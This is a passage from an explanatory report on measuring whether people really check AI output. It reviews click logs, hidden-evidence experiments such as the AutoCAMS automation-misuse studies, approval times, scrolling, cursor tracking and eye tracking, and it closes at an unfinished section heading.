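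The other project, Habito, was a phone app that showed users how physically active they had been. *Contrasting Perspectives on Engagement Across Three Digital Behavior Change Interventions* (Karapanos and Gouveia, 2026) reports that 60–70% of its usage sessions were glances, with a median length of five seconds, in which users looked only at their current activity level and did not scroll. A log of taps and scrolls inside the app would not have recorded any of these glances.

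The glances showed up in the logs because users had to open the app to see their activity level, and each opening was recorded as an event, as with the closed plan panel.

Karapanos and Gouveia also describe a follow-up in which 12 people used watch faces that displayed physical activity. Over a month, they glanced at their watches an average of 107 times a day. About 41% of the glances followed a notification, and others may have been to check the time, so the count overstates attention to the activity display. The researchers therefore examined what people did after glancing. One watch face marked each minute of the past hour as active or inactive. Wearers who glanced at it after a particularly inactive hour were more likely to start walking soon afterwards. This doesn't prove that the display prompted them to walk, because people who have sat for an hour may be about to get up anyway.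 But this kind of evidence could show that a glance had an effect, and it doesn't require a click.

### Cues designed for a glance

Some designers want people to check AI output by glancing at it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, built a writing assistant that quotes from research documents about climate change. Software compared each quotation with its source and underlined it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial one and red for a weak one. Twenty-six creative professionals worked for 20 minutes with the underlines and 20 minutes without them.

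Citation hovers averaged 3.46 per person without the cues and 21.35 with them, and the researchers concluded that the cues had increased "verification engagement". However, 525 of the 555 hovers in the version with cues were on the coloured underlines. The other version had no underlines, and its log didn't record hovers over quotations. Both versions had numbered citation badges, and hovers over these fell from about 90 in total to 30 with the cues. Because the underlines gave people a new place to point, neither the sixfold rise in total hovers nor the fall in badge hovers shows whether people checked more or less.

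Counting how often people opened a source document is a fairer comparison, since both versions allowed it. The average rose from 1.77 to 2.58 openings per person, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.256). Openings of less than 30 seconds increased significantly, from 0.35 to 1.31.

The best evidence that the colours mattered is a comparison within the version that had them. Among the 18 people who hovered over both kinds of underline, weakly matched quotations got an average of 3.24 hovers each, and strongly matched ones got 0.86. The software tracked both kinds in the same way, so unequal logging can't explain the difference. People evidently noticed the colours and paid more attention to the doubtful quotations.

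Even so, hovers are a poor measure of whether such a cue succeeds. A writer may move on when she sees a green underline, or drop the quotation when she sees a red one, without hovering over either. Xu and colleagues reviewed all 84 quotations that the software had marked as partial or weak matches and found that 79 were wrong. A writer who avoided every quotation marked in yellow or red would have avoided those errors, yet her hover log could look the same as that of a writer who never noticed the colours. If people learned to rely on the colours, the number of hovers might even fall.

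Relying on the underlines would also be risky, because Xu and colleagues reviewed only the yellow and red quotations by hand, so the number of errors under green underlines is unknown. Average trust in the assistant rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale, which is good only if the green quotations were reliable. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure whether participants detected errors. Counting how many of the 79 wrong quotations ended up in the finished scripts would have tested this more directly than counting hovers.

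*PaperTrail* (2026) treats a rise in clicks more cautiously. Its interface links the claims in an AI's answers to evidence in research papers. Participants clicked an average of 12.47 times with it and 8.26 times with a simpler version, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.137). Individual counts with the new interface varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14.96. The researchers note that extra clicks could mean that people studied the evidence more closely, were confused, or needed more clicks to do the same job. To distinguish between these explanations, they would have needed the order of the clicks or observations of people at work.

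### Low counts that other evidence supports

Chat logs, like click logs, miss checks that people make only by looking, because they record only the messages people send. Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, studied 20 people with no training in making charts, who used ChatGPT to create and interpret charts in 60 sessions. The researchers found only three attempts to verify the data, mainly questions about how ChatGPT had calculated something. But participants could have checked a chart by eye without sending a message. They must have looked at their charts, because they made 16 attempts to remove visual clutter.

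The researchers' conclusion that participants rarely verified the output is still convincing, because it doesn't depend on those three messages alone. Several participants said in interviews that they assumed ChatGPT was reliable or left the checking to it. Their average rating for intending to verify its output was 2.93 out of 5, which is weaker support because it is close to the midpoint of the scale. Their mistakes are stronger evidence. Participants wrote down 11 factually incorrect insights, none of them copied from ChatGPT. Ten came from charts that were cluttered, badly designed or unusable, so participants had looked at these charts but missed their flaws. One participant praised a chart as "very understandable", although the charts generated for that person averaged 2.4 design flaws.

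## Experiments in which every look needs a click

A plan panel that starts closed helps researchers because nobody can read the plan without leaving a record. Some experiments extend this to every piece of evidence by hiding each item until the participant clicks on it. The log then shows which items the participant opened and which they can't have seen, but people can click on an item without reading it.

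Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology used this design in a series of experiments on how carefully people check an automated aid. Like the office manager, participants had to decide whether to accept what the aid proposed or look at the evidence first, though the aid was not a language model.

### A spacecraft with hidden readings

Participants supervised AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Its subsystems normally keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other cabin conditions within safe limits on their own. Now and then a part fails, for example because a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. In the version with the most automation, each fault runs as follows:

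1. A red alarm comes on and a timer starts.
2. The automated aid displays a diagnosis of the fault.
3. The participant can compare the diagnosis with the raw readings, which are tank levels, gas flow rates and a graph of each subsystem's recent history. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, and then appears for 10 seconds.
4. The participant accepts or rejects the diagnosis. If they accept it, the aid starts the repair.
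5. If the diagnosis was right, the alarm turns green after the repair. If it was wrong, the alarm stays red and the participant has to control the faulty subsystem by hand.

Participants also have to note the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon that appears about twice a minute, so checking the aid competes with other work.

The researchers worked out in advance which readings (usually two to four) a person needs to confirm or rule out each diagnosis. Their first measure is the share of these readings that the participant opens between the alarm and the decision. The second is the time from the alarm to the decision, whether or not the decision is right.

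### Eleven people who followed a wrong diagnosis

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) had 88 engineering students do this task after two practice sessions and a skills test. They told the students the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. In both halves, the aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end.

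Reichenbach and colleagues analysed how the 44 students who had the longer run checked the aid's correct diagnoses. Those who had seen the aid fail opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%. The two groups did not differ significantly in the time they took. For a fault with three necessary readings, the gap amounts to about one extra reading every six faults, which would barely change the average time.

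When the aid gave its final wrong diagnosis, 11 of the 88 students followed it, which psychologists call a commission error. Nine of the 11 had never seen the aid fail, and two had. The difference in opened readings may not explain this gap, because the two results come largely from different students. Of the five students with the longer run who made the error, three had never seen a failure and two had. The other six errors all came from students who had the shorter run and had not seen a failure, and the paper gives no opening rates for them.

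Six of the 11 had left at least one necessary reading unopened. The other five had opened every reading they needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong, so anyone judging by the log alone would have counted them as careful checkers.

The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had decided, then asked which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened, and how the critical readings related to each other. Four of the five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. The fifth knew what the readings showed but followed the aid anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four could not fully recall the readings they had opened.

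Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that people can follow wrong advice for three reasons. They may not look at all of the evidence, they may see the contradiction and discount it, or they may open the evidence without taking it in, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". They classify ten of the 11 errors as failures of attention and only one as a decision to trust the aid over the evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey from the same year, also gives attention a central role in this kind of error.

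### Whether the students had really missed the readings

This conclusion rests on very few people. Looking without seeing accounted for four of the 11 errors (36%), but the 95% interval for that share runs from about 11% to 69%. The difference in recall is more secure. If gaps in recall were unrelated to following the wrong diagnosis, a split as uneven as four in five against four in 77 would occur about twice in 10,000 tries.

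A bigger problem is that the questions tested memory. Although the students answered right after their decision, those who caught the error had based that decision on the odd reading, which would have made it easy to remember. A student who briefly noticed the low nitrogen flow and then accepted the diagnosis did not have that reason to remember it. The three students who remembered a normal flow gave the value that the wrong diagnosis implied. They may have misread the value because they expected it to be normal, or they may have inferred it afterwards from the diagnosis.

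*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an earlier experiment whose evidence doesn't depend on recall, and gives a fuller account of the 88 students. In the earlier experiment, 42 students each worked with one of three versions of the aid, which gave 18 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every necessary reading. The readings were clear enough to interpret without the aid, since 13 of 14 students who had no aid identified the same fault correctly.

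The students who were caught out also spent less time on each reading they opened, but only when the aid was wrong. The students who noticed the error then slowed down sharply, while the others kept their usual pace. A student who saw the contradiction and chose to disregard it would probably have paused, so the steady pace suggests that most of the students who were caught out hadn't noticed it.

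The timing doesn't explain why some students noticed, since noticing something odd is itself a reason to slow down. The average for those who followed the aid also includes the seven who left readings unopened. Manzey and colleagues considered these data "not fully conclusive", so they added the recall questions to their next experiment. The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion, so at least some students probably opened the decisive reading without taking it in.

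It is less certain that the students looked at a reading than that they opened it. The log records that a reading was on the screen for 10 seconds, but a student working through a familiar routine could click on one reading while looking at another. In some cases of "looking-but-not-seeing", students may therefore have opened a reading without looking at it. Only an eye tracker could distinguish the two. Looking without seeing does occur, however. Manzey and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study in which pilots looked at an indicator and still made an error about what it showed.

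### When the record of opened readings is informative

The share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis varies widely between AutoCAMS experiments. Manzey and colleagues put it at 21% to 75% in earlier studies. The high figure comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), which reports it as 74% of 23 students. The overall rate among the 88 students was only 12.5%, partly because half of them had already seen the aid fail. Among those who hadn't, it was 20.5%.

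The record of opened readings was much more informative in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues. Students who caught the final error had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it. Only 20% of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed, compared with 61% and 45% in the two later experiments.

The difference probably reflects how much checking varied. Students in the 2008 experiment opened an average of 60% of the relevant readings, so careful and careless students could differ widely. In the later experiments, nearly everyone opened nearly everything necessary, so the count could no longer distinguish careful participants from careless ones. As with the closed plan panel, the record is conclusive only when a reading was left unopened, because someone can open a reading without checking it.

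The count also depends on which readings the researchers include. Manzey and colleagues distinguished the necessary readings from a larger set of relevant ones, not all of which were essential. As students gained experience with the aid, they opened fewer of the relevant readings but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. Someone who counted only the larger set might have concluded that the students were growing careless, when they had mostly learned which readings they needed.

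### What the extra click does to behaviour

Hiding the evidence makes checking more laborious, and people check less when it takes more effort. In the AutoCAMS experiment with 42 students, participants completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex ones, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch what happened. Students with the most automated version of the aid were especially likely to skip these interventions.

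Researchers who study decision-making have argued for years about how much a single click or mouse movement matters. Many of them use Mouselab, a program that hides the facts about each option in a grid of boxes. *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* describes the classic version, in which participants choose between bets and click on boxes to reveal the possible winnings and their probabilities. In a web version, participants open a box by resting the pointer on it. Its developer, Martijn Willemsen, describes this version in *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) as a cheap and simple tool that works rather like an eye tracker.

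Franco-Watkins and Johnson (2011), in *Applying the decision moving window to risky choice*, tested how closely eye tracking and mouse tracking agree. Seventy-eight students chose between pairs of gambles, each pair described by eight numbers. One group saw all the numbers at once while an eye tracker followed their gaze. A second group had to move the pointer onto a number to reveal it. For a third group, the numbers were also hidden, but each appeared when the participant looked at its box.

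| | All numbers visible | Hidden until the eyes land on the box | Hidden until the pointer reaches the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a look | 0.27 seconds | 0.47 seconds | 0.57 seconds |
| Share of the eight numbers looked at | 91.2% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Share of looks that returned to a number already seen | 49% | 31% | 38% |

People who had to use the mouse took longer to decide than either of the other groups, which didn't differ from each other, so the mouse seems to account for the extra time. But hiding the numbers made people look at each one for longer and go back less often, even when no mouse was involved.

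Fewer second looks are a serious drawback in a study of verification, because comparing a plan with a database, or a diagnosis with a set of readings, means going back and forth between them. Franco-Watkins and Johnson suggest that people double-check more when looking again takes little effort. Gray, Sims and colleagues offer a general explanation in *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis*: people decide how much to look and how much to remember based on small differences in time. If looking again requires a click, more people will rely on what they remember.

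Requiring a click for every look can produce the superficial behaviour it seems to reveal. Mouselab studies had repeatedly found that people under time pressure use simple rules and ignore much of the information. In *Multiple-reason decision making based on automatic processing*, Glöckner and Betsch argue that this may result from the program's limits on searching rather than from limits of the mind. When they displayed the information openly, people could weigh all of it very quickly.

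*Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation*, in which people chose between mobile phones, however, reports only minor differences between Mouselab and eye tracking in how people searched and how they described their strategies. Hiding facts in boxes may therefore be adequate for finding out which ones people consult in a small, well-defined choice. It is riskier for measuring how often people would check something in ordinary use, because that depends partly on how much effort checking takes.

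### When most people don't click

In AutoCAMS, trained students with explicit instructions opened more than 90% of the necessary readings. Ha, Kern and colleagues (2020) gave no such training or instructions in *Expectation Versus Reality*. They asked paid online workers to explore a map of 2,915 restaurants in Toronto and one of 1,951 crimes in St. Louis, and to write down anything interesting they found. Coloured pins showed the type of restaurant or crime. The researchers needed people to click because they wanted to test software that rearranged the pins according to what a person had clicked on.

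In Ha and colleagues' first experiment, resting the pointer on a pin brought up a short description, and clicking on it added a card with the full details. The 200 participants clicked on only nine restaurants and seven crimes on average. The second experiment, also with 200 participants, removed the pop-up description, so people had to click to see any details. A minority who clicked heavily raised the averages to 40 restaurants and 23 crimes, but 110 of the 200 participants clicked on fewer than five pins.

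Removing the pop-up may not explain the whole increase, because the researchers also told the second group that obvious findings would earn no bonus. More importantly, the pins remained visible, so participants could see at a glance that one area had many Chinese restaurants, or that most of the crimes were thefts, and write that down without opening anything. More than 90% of the findings in both experiments were shallow observations of this kind. The low counts show that requiring a click to view a point doesn't ensure that people will click, especially if they can finish the task without it. But the task didn't require anyone to check particular points, so people may not have neglected any evidence they needed.

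A designer who made people click to see the evidence for an AI's plan, in order to get better logs, would run the same risk. The log would record exactly who opened the evidence, but fewer people might look at it than if it were in plain view.

It would also treat someone who never wanted to check the same as someone who found checking too much trouble. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the two. In some rounds, participants can see a personal AI's recommendation only if they type in a code before time runs out. They may not try, or they may try and fail. Researchers can therefore use the log to distinguish people who looked for advice from people who obtained it.

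### Clicking to sharpen a blurred picture

A variant of the method blurs the evidence instead of hiding it completely. In *BubbleView*, Kim, Bylinskii and colleagues (2017) showed online participants blurred charts, photographs and web pages. Each click sharpened a small circle of the picture, imitating the way the eye sees detail only at the centre of its gaze. Wijntjes and van Zuijlen (2021) explain in *Sketch-and-test* that people use the blurry view at the edge of their vision to decide where to look next, and that a blurred picture lets them choose their clicks in a similar way.

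Kim and colleagues compared the clicks with eye-tracking records of other people who had viewed the same pictures. They combined the clicks of about ten people into a map and measured how well it predicted where the viewers had looked. The map did about 90% as well as a map made from other viewers' eye movements for charts, and up to about 78% as well for web pages. Ranking the parts of a chart, such as the title and the axes, by clicks gave almost the same order of importance as ranking them by eye movements.

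These results concern groups, so they can't be used to reconstruct what one person saw. People describing charts made 0.3 to 0.5 clicks a second, while viewers in the eye-tracking study made 3.9 fixations a second. The click rate was low partly because people spent most of their time typing. But even when people only had to look at a picture, clicking took about three times as long as natural viewing. Kim and colleagues note that their method misses unconscious eye movements, because each click is a deliberate choice. The method could help a designer learn which parts of an AI's report readers consider important, but it would miss many of the quick glances one reader might use to check the report.

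The method also misses what people can see in the default view without clicking, which is a problem when the blur is too weak. In one graphic design, people could recognise a drawing of an eye in the blurred version, so it attracted few clicks even though other people had marked it as important. Making the circles smaller gives a more precise record but takes participants more work, and the researchers dropped their smallest size after participants complained that the task was too difficult.

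## Time on screen, scrolling and cursor movement

A designer can measure time without hiding anything or adding a click. The office manager's log already records when the plan appeared and when she approved it, and the time between the two is the longest she can have spent reading it before approving. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists "approval latency", the time a person takes to approve an agent's proposal, among the evidence that human approval is a real control. It also lists rates of editing and rejection, and checks on samples of the reviewers' work. If people approve as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy states.

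### What an approval time can rule out

In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert combined 190 studies of 18,573 people and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. The table applies these speeds, and two faster ones proposed by the reading researcher Carver, to the office manager's 600-word plan.

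| Way of going through the plan | Words a minute | Time for 600 words |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, slow end of the usual range | 175 | 3 min 26 s |
| Reading, average | 238 | 2 min 31 s |
| Reading, fast end of the usual range | 300 | 2 min |
| Skimming for ideas | 450 | 1 min 20 s |
| Scanning for particular words | 650 | 55 s |

Someone who approves the 600-word plan after 20 seconds would have had to read 1,800 words a minute to finish it. Brysbaert cites an earlier review which concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without severe loss of understanding, so a user who approves the plan in under 36 seconds can't have read all of it properly. But 20 seconds is enough to read about 80 words at average speed, so the user could have found the step that deletes customer records, read it carefully and skipped the rest.

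A long time on screen rules out much less than a short one, because the user may have left the window open while doing something else. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of 100 users read the whole plan, each taking at least two minutes, and that 15 of the other 40 leave it open for that long without reading it all. A time of two minutes or more then raises the estimated probability of a full reading from 60% to 80% (60 of 75 users), and a shorter time lowers it to zero.

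The office manager approved the plan after three minutes, long enough to read it once at 200 words a minute. If she read at the average speed, she had only about half a minute left to look anything up in the database. Her approval time is therefore stronger evidence that she didn't compare the plan thoroughly with the records than that she didn't read it.

Looking for errors can also take longer than ordinary reading. Brysbaert describes tests in which students had to mark a word that didn't fit in each paragraph. On one test with college-level text, students averaged 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At those speeds, the plan would take about four to four and a half minutes. On a similar test with very easy text, students reached about 309 words a minute, so the time depends heavily on how difficult the plan is.

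These limits hold only if reading time is measured from when the text begins to appear. If a plan appears gradually over 40 seconds and the log records only the time it finished, someone who approves 20 seconds later has had a minute to read. Someone who approves a revised plan may need to read only the changes.

Averages can also hide quick approvals. If a user approves nine plans in ten seconds each and leaves the tenth open for an hour, the average is more than six minutes. The share of approvals too fast for a full reading is more informative than the average. This is also true for institutions that record seconds per case.

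### How the task changes the meaning of time

Researchers who study web search have long hoped to use display time, the time a page stays open, to infer people's interest without asking them. *Display Time as Implicit Feedback* (Kelly and Belkin, 2004) tested this with seven doctoral students, who used laptops with logging software for 14 weeks. Each week the students sorted pages they had visited by task, such as shopping or writing a dissertation, and rated how useful each page had been.

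For six of the seven students, display time had no significant relationship with usefulness. It did differ significantly between tasks for five of them. One student kept news pages open longer than shopping pages, and another kept news pages open longer than pages about jobs. The students also differed from one another, and one consistently kept pages open longer than the rest. A sample of seven is too small to show how common these patterns are, but it does show that the same display time can mean different things depending on the person and the task.

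A company that compared review times across kinds of AI output would have the same problem. An employee may spend four minutes on a draft newsletter because she enjoys it, and 30 seconds on an invoice because she has only one figure to check. Comparing her time on one invoice with her usual time on similar invoices would avoid part of the problem. A short time could still reflect a successful check, as when a colleague spots the one dangerous line in ten seconds.

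Kelly and Belkin also found that display time depended on where they recorded it. They had display times from software on the laptops and from a server that handled the students' web traffic. For the 2,776 pages with both, the correlation was 0.013, so the two were practically unrelated, and Kelly and Belkin discarded the server's times. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the laptop software ended a page's display time when the student did something in another program, while the server recorded only requests for web pages.

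### When time and clicks disagree

Researchers sometimes treat time and clicks as interchangeable measures of checking. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) recorded both in *Check the box!*, in which 93 people, mostly students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated the applicants' suitability. The researchers planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise.

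The first screen showed the ratings. Participants could discover the errors only by opening pages about the applicants' backgrounds, which led to further pages of detail. One group received a warning that similar systems had made errors, along with an instruction to check all relevant information. A second group read about their legal responsibility for the decision, and a control group received neither. Kupfer and colleagues used time, clicks and pages visited as indicators of "verification intensity". The table gives averages for the first job, with standard deviations in brackets.

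| | Control group (28 people) | Group warned of errors (33 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Time on background pages | 234 s (185) | 121 s (145) |
| Clicks on background pages | 27.5 (20.6) | 33.3 (23.4) |
| Time on detail pages | 48 s (77) | 74 s (62) |
| Detail pages visited | 8.3 (9.1) | 15.2 (11.1) |
| Suitable applicants chosen, out of five | 4.10 (0.74) | 4.39 (0.86) |

On the background pages, the warned group seems to have checked about half as much as the control group when measured by time, but about a fifth more when measured by clicks. Both measures varied greatly within each group. The difference in clicks is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

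The difference in time is harder to interpret. It is 2.6 times its standard error, which would normally count as statistically significant, yet Kupfer and colleagues report no significant difference in time for this job. They also say the warned group tended to score higher on every indicator at every level, which contradicts the 121 seconds, so that figure may be a misprint. But for the second job, the warned group again spent less time on the background pages (244 seconds against 285) and clicked more (35 times against 29), although both differences are small compared with the spread.

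If the figures are right, warned participants may have passed quickly through the background pages on their way to the detail pages. They spent 26 seconds longer on the detail pages, but that makes up for less than a quarter of the missing time.

Across all participants, people who spent more time on the background pages or clicked more tended to choose more suitable applicants. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, time on these pages had correlations of 0.39 and 0.35 with the quality of the choices for the two jobs, and clicks had correlations of 0.39 and 0.34. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in quality, so neither measure predicts the quality of one person's decision well.

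The correlations also don't establish that the extra checking improved the choices, because more capable or motivated people may both look at more and choose better. The warning provides a better test because the researchers assigned it at random. Warned participants visited nearly twice as many detail pages for the first job, but did not choose significantly better applicants for either job. They still rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72 in the control group. The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average.

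Kupfer and colleagues also excluded four people who were unusually fast on both jobs. Researchers often do this to remove participants who aren't taking a study seriously, but it may also remove those who most readily accept the dashboard's recommendations.

### Pauses before accepting a line of code

*To Tab or Not to Tab* compares time directly with whether people caught errors. Its 55 participants, students in a first-year programming course, had an hour to solve one Java problem. A tool called Clover suggested single lines of code, which they could accept by pressing Tab. The researchers deliberately made some suggestions unsuitable without telling the students. For example, a student who needed to increase a counter might see a line that decreased it. Students failed these "attention checks" by accepting the suggestion and passed by rejecting or ignoring it.

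Dwell time in this study is the time from when a suggestion appeared to the student's next action. It averaged 12.2 seconds, and individual students' averages ranged from 1.7 to 39.1. Students with longer dwell times failed a smaller share of the attention checks, but the correlation was weak (−0.26). With only 55 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to zero.

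The share of suggestions that students accepted with Tab correlated much more strongly with failure (0.73). This correlation is partly built into the measure, because accepting an unsuitable line counts as failing, so a student who accepts every suggestion fails every check however carefully she reads.

The link with dwell time could also arise without careful reading. Clover shows a suggestion when the student stops typing. A student who stops to reread the assignment, never looks at the suggestion, and then types her own line would have a long dwell time and pass the check. At 238 words a minute, a ten-word line would take two and a half seconds to read. Code can take longer to read than prose, but students were probably doing something other than reading the suggestion for some of the average 12.2 seconds.

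Short dwell times have several explanations too. The researchers note that an experienced programmer may recognise a bad line at once. Students with shorter dwell times ran their code more often (a correlation of −0.47), and some of them may have accepted lines quickly and then looked for mistakes in the program's output, a form of checking that dwell time does not measure.

Dwell time correlated weakly and negatively (−0.17) with the number of tests a student's program passed. To find out whether pausing helps people catch errors, researchers would have to impose the pause, for instance by disabling the Tab key for a few seconds for randomly chosen students.

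### Scrolling and the visible part of the page

A long plan may not fit on the screen, so the total time doesn't show which parts the user saw. Software can record the visible area, or viewport, each time the user scrolls or zooms, and add up how long each passage was in view. If the last third of a plan never came into view, the user can't have read it there before approving it. But scrolling to the end doesn't show that the user read it, especially if the "Approve" button is there. The office manager's whole plan fitted in its panel, so a visible-area log would add no information to the three-minute total.

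*Towards Better Measurement of Attention and Satisfaction in Mobile Search* (Lagun, Hsieh and colleagues) compared visible-area logs with eye tracking on a phone. It had usable data from 24 people, who looked up answers on pages of Google search results. The time a result was in view had a correlation of about 0.7 with the time people's eyes rested on it, so one accounts for about half of the variation in the other. That is a good result for a measure that needs no eye tracker, since three or four results could be in view at once. The small screen helped, as did the fact that people looked mostly at its top half. On a desktop monitor, which shows much more text at once, time in view would probably be a poorer guide to what someone looked at.

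In this study, some pages included a box meant to answer the question directly. When people scrolled further past the box and spent longer on the results below it, they tended to be less satisfied with the answer. Someone who scrolls past an AI's summary to the evidence underneath may likewise have found the summary unconvincing, and may be checking it more carefully than a satisfied reader who stops at the top.

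A visible-area log also can't show which of the visible words a person read. That requires word-by-word eye tracking, such as the method in *Reading Protocol* (Hienert, Kern and colleagues, 2019).

### The cursor as a stand-in for the eyes

Because people often point at what they are looking at, some companies sell maps of cursor movement as maps of attention. Huang, White and Buscher (2012), in *User See, User Point*, tested this assumption by recording the eye and cursor movements of 36 people during 32 web searches each. The table shows the distance between gaze and cursor on the search results pages. The distances in centimetres are conversions for the study's 17-inch monitor.

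| What the cursor was doing | Share of time | Median distance from gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Staying still for at least a second | 58.8% | 233 pixels (6.2 cm) |
| Moving while the person examined the page | 32.9% | 167 pixels (4.4 cm) |
| Following a line of text | 2.5% | 150 pixels (4.0 cm) |
| Moving in the last second before a click | 5.7% | 77 pixels (2.0 cm) |
| Clicking | – | 74 pixels (2.0 cm) |

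The cursor was closest to the gaze when people clicked, and ordinary logs already record clicks. Most of the time the cursor was still, and the eyes were typically several centimetres away from it. People rarely traced the text with the cursor as they read. When they did move it towards something they had looked at, it arrived about 0.7 seconds later on average, so a quick glance could be over before the cursor moved.

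Individual habits affected cursor movement more than the search task did. The average distance between cursor and gaze was about 130 pixels for some people and about 280 for others. The share of time that the cursor stayed still ranged from 29% to 79%. If a company ranks its reviewers by cursor activity, the ranking could therefore reflect how they habitually use the mouse.

Huang and colleagues improved the estimate of where people were looking by accounting for how long the page had been open, how long the cursor had been still and where it went next. This reduced the typical error from 237 to 181 pixels, which is still almost five centimetres. They called the claim that the cursor approximates gaze "misguided" because its accuracy depends so much on time and behaviour.

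The cursor was even further from people's gaze on the pages they opened from the search results. Huang, White and Dumais (2011), in *No Clicks, No Problem*, analysed the same eye-tracking sessions and found an average distance of 215 pixels on those pages, compared with 178 on the results pages. They suggest that the more varied layout and content may explain the difference. An AI's plan or report is probably more like these pages than a list of search results.

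Cursor records can still show some attention that clicks miss. In the same paper, Huang and colleagues collected cursor data from 366,473 searches by Microsoft employees. For one search about the last episode of the television series *Lost*, people often moved the cursor over the fourth result, but nobody clicked it. Like the clicks on blurred pictures, such movements are better evidence about a group than about one person.

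The cursor also follows the eyes more closely when the interface requires people to use it. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the cursor movements of 59 online workers as they read AI chatbots' answers, and estimated their gaze through their webcams. Cursor and gaze positions were only weakly correlated for short answers, but strongly correlated for medium and long ones, because people had to move the cursor into the text box to scroll through them.

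Chang and colleagues tried to predict which of two answers a person preferred. Software that used only the text was right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the cursor and gaze data raised its accuracy to 64%. Some people in the data barely read the answers. Such people may be more common than they are in this data, because the researchers removed 24 of the original 83 workers after screening for little recorded reading and for weak summaries of the conversations.

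The prediction software relied much more on gaze for short answers than for long ones. The office manager's plan was longer than a typical short answer, but it also fitted on the screen without scrolling. She didn't need to move the cursor into the panel, so the cursor's position would be weak evidence of where she was looking.

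## Eye tracking: where people look when an AI advises them

An eye tracker on the office manager's desk would have recorded whether she looked at the plan and whether her eyes moved between the plan and the customer database. Neither her log nor her cursor could record this. Researchers have started to use eye trackers to study people who receive advice from an AI, in small studies under controlled conditions.

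### From eye positions to attention

Most eye trackers shine infrared light at the eyes and film them. In the dominant method, according to *Enhancing precision in human neuroscience*, software works out the direction of gaze from the pupil and from the reflection of the light on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. The experimenter first calibrates the tracker by asking the person to look at points in known positions. In the studies below, the tracker then took between 60 and 1,000 readings a second, which software turned into measures in four steps:

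1. It sorts the readings into fixations and the quick jumps between them, called saccades.
2. It assigns each fixation to an area of interest, a region that the researchers have marked out, such as the AI's advice or the evidence.
3. It adds up the length of the fixations in each area to get the dwell time.
4. It counts how often the gaze moves from one area to another.

The results depend on what counts as a fixation. Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026) set a minimum of 100 milliseconds in *From Tokens to Structure*, a study of how people read code, while Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) set it at 200 in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, a study of code review. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked doctors' gaze in a simulated hospital ward. Fixations on the patient dummy averaged 135 milliseconds, so a typical one would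 not have counted under the 200-millisecond minimum. Readers often can't tell which rule a study used. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a systematic review, found that only seven of 23 studies fully reported their numerical limits.

*The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7* discusses three aspects of data quality: accuracy (how close the recorded gaze is to the true gaze), precision (how steady the readings are while the eye is still) and data loss. In the study by Su and colleagues, participants rested their chin and forehead on a support 60 centimetres from the screen, and the average error was about 0.4 degrees, or just under half a centimetre. The cursor is a much less accurate guide, since it is typically several centimetres from the gaze. But half a centimetre is about the height of a line of text, so a tracker can identify which panel someone looked at more reliably than which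 line.

Researchers who treat eye-tracking data as a measure of attention have to assume that people are thinking about what they look at. That assumption probably failed for some students in the spacecraft simulation. People can also notice large or colourful things at the edge of their vision without looking straight at them.

People don't always look at AI output to check it. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026), people chose between two AI-generated images, and software predicted their choice from their gaze with 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They looked longer at the image they chose, fixated on it more often and returned to it more. A long look at an AI's draft may therefore mean only that the reader likes it.

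### Chest X-rays

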